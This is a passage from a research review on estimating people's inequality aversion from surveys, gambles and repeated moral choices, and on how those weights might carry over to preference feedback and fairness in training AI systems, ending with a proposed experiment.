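A direct survey question avoids some of these problems because it gives respondents the utilities. Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, asked a representative sample of 2,068 UK adults how important it is to raise someone's life satisfaction by one point on a scale from 0 to 10. Moving someone from 2 to 3 counted as 100, and respondents set a dial between 0 and 100 for each higher step. The median answer was 83 for moving someone from 3 to 4 and 49 for moving someone from 9 to 10.

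These answers imply a p of about 0.52. Layard and Oparina report the result as an inequality-aversion parameter of 0.48, which equals 1 − p. (They call it α, but it isn't the Fehr–Schmidt α.)

Many respondents found the task hard. Among the 21% who said the questions made no sense at all, the typical answer implied a p of 1.10, a very slight preference for helping people who were already satisfied. Among those who said the questions made complete sense, p was 0.39. Layard and Oparina conclude that their overall figure may understate the public's aversion to inequality. Careless answers would have this effect, because someone who sets the dials at random gives every step the same importance on average. The dial could also have affected the answers, because it stopped anyone from rating a higher step above 100.

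Estimates of p depend heavily on the type of question. Layard and Oparina report that studies of income usually find a p between 0.5 and 0.9 when people judge a transfer from someone richer to someone poorer. When people choose between whole societies, one richer and one more equal, p ranges from 0 to below −2. At p = −2, a spectator would let a richer stranger fall from 25 to just over 1 so that a poorer one could rise from 1 to 4.

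### From life-satisfaction gambles to advice for AI

In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025) used gambles and found a much stronger aversion to inequality. Their 300 participants in the UK read descriptions of five lives, from excellent to very hard. In the societal task, they chose between a policy that gave everyone the same life and one that gave some people a better life and others a worse one. At first, the unequal policy gave half the population the worse life. Each time a participant refused it, that share fell, to 1 in 5, then 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and eventually 1 in a million. An earlier task offered the same odds in a medical decision about the participant's own life. All the choices were hypothetical.

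Cooper and colleagues calculated the ratio of the weight participants gave a step down to the weight they gave a step up. Excluding gambles that involved death, the median ratio was 2.2 for personal risk and 4.0 for inequality in society. About 87% of participants were averse to inequality, and 73% were more averse to it than to personal risk.

These ratios are imprecise because the odds were widely spaced. Someone who refuses at 1 in 2 but accepts at 1 in 5 has a ratio between 1 and 4, which the study records as 2.2. Someone who refuses at 1 in 5 but accepts at 1 in 10 has a ratio between 4 and 9, recorded as 6.1. For each non-fatal gamble, the median was 2.2 in the personal task and 6.1 in the societal task, a difference of one step on the list of odds. The personal gambles always came first, so the order may also have contributed to the difference.

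Small errors in the ratio compound between the bottom of the scale and the top. If every two-point improvement is worth a quarter of the one below it, moving someone from 8 to 10 is worth 1/64 as much as moving someone from 2 to 4. With a ratio of 2 instead of 4, it is worth 1/8 as much. Layard and Oparina put this relative worth between about 2% and over 12% for Cooper and colleagues' gambles, depending on how they combine individuals, and above 50% for their own direct ratings. These figures correspond to a power-mean p between about −0.8 and −2.3 for the gambles and roughly 0.5 for the direct ratings.

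Cooper and colleagues conclude that AI systems making decisions for others should be more cautious, because people seem to take more care with others' lives than with their own. They add that designers may not need to account much for ideology, since inequality aversion was unrelated to political views. The study didn't test either recommendation, and no participant judged a decision by an AI system. Participants in the societal task were also told that the policy would affect them too, so their answers combine concern about inequality with fear for themselves.

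The correlation with politics is also uncertain. It was −0.05, but with about 270 people it could plausibly be anywhere from −0.17 to 0.07. This rules out a strong link but not a weak one.

How cautious the AI system should be depends on how the researcher interprets the gambles. Average life satisfaction in the UK was 7.45. Across four versions of the calculation, participants' choices implied that they would accept an average between 0.46 and 1.76 points lower if everyone had the same level. Correcting for people's tendency to overweight small probabilities changed the range to 0.30 to 0.74. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that a system would make drastically different recommendations if it treated the aversion as a bias rather than a genuine preference. They also say that no system that needs these weights should operate without human supervision.

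### Moral choices that change when repeated

When people change their answers, a system that learns from them has to distinguish changed values from careless answers. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney, and repeated some of the questions over ten sessions in two weeks. In controversial cases, an average of 10% to 18% of a person's answers differed from their usual one. In the second of the two studies, the figure for uncontroversial cases was 1% or less.

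Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. The patients differed in up to eight ways, including the years of life they would gain, how many children depended on them and how much they used to drink. Between 6% and 20% of answers differed from the person's usual choice, and such answers were more common when the case involved more trade-offs.

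These percentages understate how inconsistent people are. Someone who picks patient A 80% of the time departs from their usual choice in 20% of answers, but any two of their answers will differ 32% of the time. Someone who decided ten answers by tossing a coin would depart from their usual choice only 38% of the time on average, because the usual choice is whichever option came up more often.

Some people seemed to simplify their rule over the sessions, relying more on the feature that mattered most to them. Others kept changing how much importance they gave each feature. Keswani and colleagues point out that people could simplify because they are tired or because they are working out what they believe. A developer would want to learn from people's considered views and ignore the effects of tiredness, but can't tell the two apart from choices alone.

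Instability also affected the models that Keswani and colleagues trained separately on each person's choices. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. Predictions for the least stable group also generally got worse as more time passed since training.

The kidney studies are encouraging for clear cases, where people rarely change their minds. But they don't provide a value of p. A participant may favor a patient because of need, expected benefit or past behavior, and only some of these reasons concern inequality.

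### Whose judgements count?

Annotators from different groups can disagree about what is fair. In *Whose preferences?* (2024), people judged how a platform should moderate two comments that mentioned different social groups. Their judgements differed significantly by race, age, politics, education and LGBTQ+ identity, and models trained on the judgements differed too. Fairness here means treating comparable comments alike, so these judgements can't be converted into α, β or p.

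The study also found that giving equal weight to models trained on different groups worked better across combinations of demographic characteristics than training one model on everyone's annotations. The choice of weighting can change the majority decision. Suppose 70% of 80 annotators from one group would remove a comment, but only 10% of 20 annotators from another would. Support for removal is 58% if every annotator counts equally and 40% if the two groups count equally.

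Pooling can also hide how strongly people feel. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual training method largely avoids the question of how to combine conflicting preferences. Suppose one person prefers X to Y by 3 units of utility, and two others prefer Y by 1 unit each. In the logistic model with μ = 1, they choose X 95%, 27% and 27% of the time. The average is just under 50%, so pooled feedback slightly favors Y, although X has the larger total utility.

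Wojtowicz and colleagues propose estimating each person's preferences separately and then choosing a rule for combining them. If everyone's utility is a weighted sum of known features of the options, a developer can calculate how a system would affect each person's welfare, then maximise the total or limit the harm to any one person. Doing either still depends on comparing different people's utilities. In the example, the first person might feel more strongly than the others or just answer more carefully, and we can't tell which from choices alone.

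Inequality aversion can also guide which people a developer asks about their preferences. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) consider an AI system that predicts most people's preferences, but predicts some people's better than others'. The developer can check only some of the predictions with real people. The paper's method scores how accurately the training data represent each person and selects the questions that most improve a welfare function of those scores.

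With p = 1, the method simply raises average accuracy. With a lower p, it gives priority to people whom the data represent poorly. The main inequality-averse setting uses p = −5 and adds 0.5 to every score. An equally informative question is then worth about four times as much for someone with a score of 0.6 as for someone with 0.9. This setting also doubles the weight of a group the developer has chosen to prioritise.

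In tests on synthetic personas, checking 20% of the comparisons under this setting closed 75–86% of the gap between training on AI predictions alone and training on correct labels alone. But the aversion is to unequal label accuracy, not unequal payoffs, and Ding and colleagues chose its strength themselves. People who accept some income inequality might still want every group's views represented equally well, so a p from a spectator task is not a sound basis for choosing the setting here.

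### Language models as the ones who divide

Language models' answers depend on whether they propose an allocation or pick one from a menu. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, gave four models from 2024 ten problems that Herreiner and Puppe had given people in 2007. Each problem listed several goods and how much each recipient valued them, and the task was to find the fairest allocation.

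People often chose the allocation that left recipients equally well off, while the models rarely did unless it had some other attractive property. The models more often chose allocations in which nobody would prefer someone else's share. When there was also money to hand out, people often used it to reduce inequality, but GPT-4o was the only model that did.

When given a menu of allocations, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently favored equality. One explanation is that proposing an allocation requires a search. In a small example from the paper, a planner divides three goods between two people and can leave any good unassigned. One of the 27 possible allocations gives both people 35. A model might prefer that allocation but fail to find it, and a fairness weight inferred from its proposals would then reflect its search skill as well as its preferences.

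These models are several generations old, so the results may not describe current systems. The human answers also came from the original questionnaire, so only the models switched between proposing and choosing. A fairer comparison would test both people and models in both formats.

### Four conditions for transfer

The laboratory tasks that measure α and β put the chooser's own money at stake, whereas annotators usually judge outcomes for other people. The evidence on whether this difference matters is mixed. Cooper and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 between aversion to personal risk and aversion to inequality in society, so people who were more averse to one tended to be more averse to the other. But the strength of the two aversions differed, and aversion to personal risk is not the same as β. Hosseini and Khanna report that making the decision-maker one of the recipients had no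 significant effect on people's answers, although it changed the answers of all four models. However, a questionnaire gives people little reason to favor themselves. A spectator's p is therefore a better starting point for annotators than α or β.

None of these studies compares money with text, and the closest evidence compares income with life satisfaction. Layard and Oparina's result is close to what studies of income find with simple transfers, while both Cooper and colleagues' gambles and choices between whole societies suggest a stronger aversion. The type of question seems to matter more than whether the good is income or life satisfaction, so a weight might carry over to a new subject if the format stayed the same. Text is a bigger change, though, because it also varies in tone, accuracy and style, which may influence an annotator more than the distribution does.

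Evidence is also missing on what happens when annotators must guess the consequences of the answers they compare. Suppose two answers advise an employer how to divide a bonus, and the developer treats them as (16, 4) and (9, 9). Choosing the equal division suggests a p below 0.5. But if the annotator expects the worker who gets 4 to quit and end up with nothing, the first option becomes (16, 0), and even someone who cares only about the total would choose (9, 9). The developer could therefore misestimate p even if the annotator's fairness weight were the same as in the laboratory.

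The evidence counts against using pooled weights to predict individuals. Keswani and colleagues' pooled model had a higher error rate than their individual models in every group of participants. However, the pooled model was a fine-tuned GPT-2 and the individual ones were smaller neural networks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pooling. The differences between groups of annotators also count against using pooled weights this way, as do the opposing types that Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk found in the laboratory. For a policy that applies to everyone, a pooled weight may still be reasonable if the developer can defend how it combines people's preferences.

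### A direct test

None of these studies elicited fairness weights from the same people both in a laboratory task and through feedback on AI answers. A direct test could change one condition at a time:

| Task | What the participant judges | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (20, 2) or (x, x), with the first payoff going to the participant | |
| 2 | The same pairs for two strangers | no stake of their own |
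| 3 | Two AI answers advising an employer to divide a bonus in these ways, with the payoffs stated | text |
| 4 | Similar answers without the payoffs | guessed consequences |

The researcher would vary x and record where each person switches to the equal option. In the first three tasks, these switching points can be compared without a formula. They should differ between the first two tasks, because most people favor their own money. Someone with a β of 0.35 switches at 13.7 when they are ahead, while a spectator who cares only about the total switches at 11. The comparison is useful for testing whether people who give up more of their own money for equality also sacrifice more of the total as spectators.

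If weights carry over from money to text, participants should switch at the same points in the second and third tasks. After the fourth task, participants would state the payoffs they had expected from each answer. If a person's p from the second task predicts their choices with these expected payoffs but not with the developer's figures, the weight has carried over, and the failed prediction comes from the developer's assumptions about the consequences.

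The researcher should randomize the order of the tasks and the range of x to measure how much each affects the answers. Everyone would repeat some questions two weeks later. This would show how much of any mismatch between tasks is ordinary inconsistency, since a person's answers in two tasks can't be expected to agree better than their answers to the same task on two occasions. To test pooling, the researcher would fit the same kind of model to each person separately and to everyone together, then compare how well the two versions predict answers not used to fit either one.
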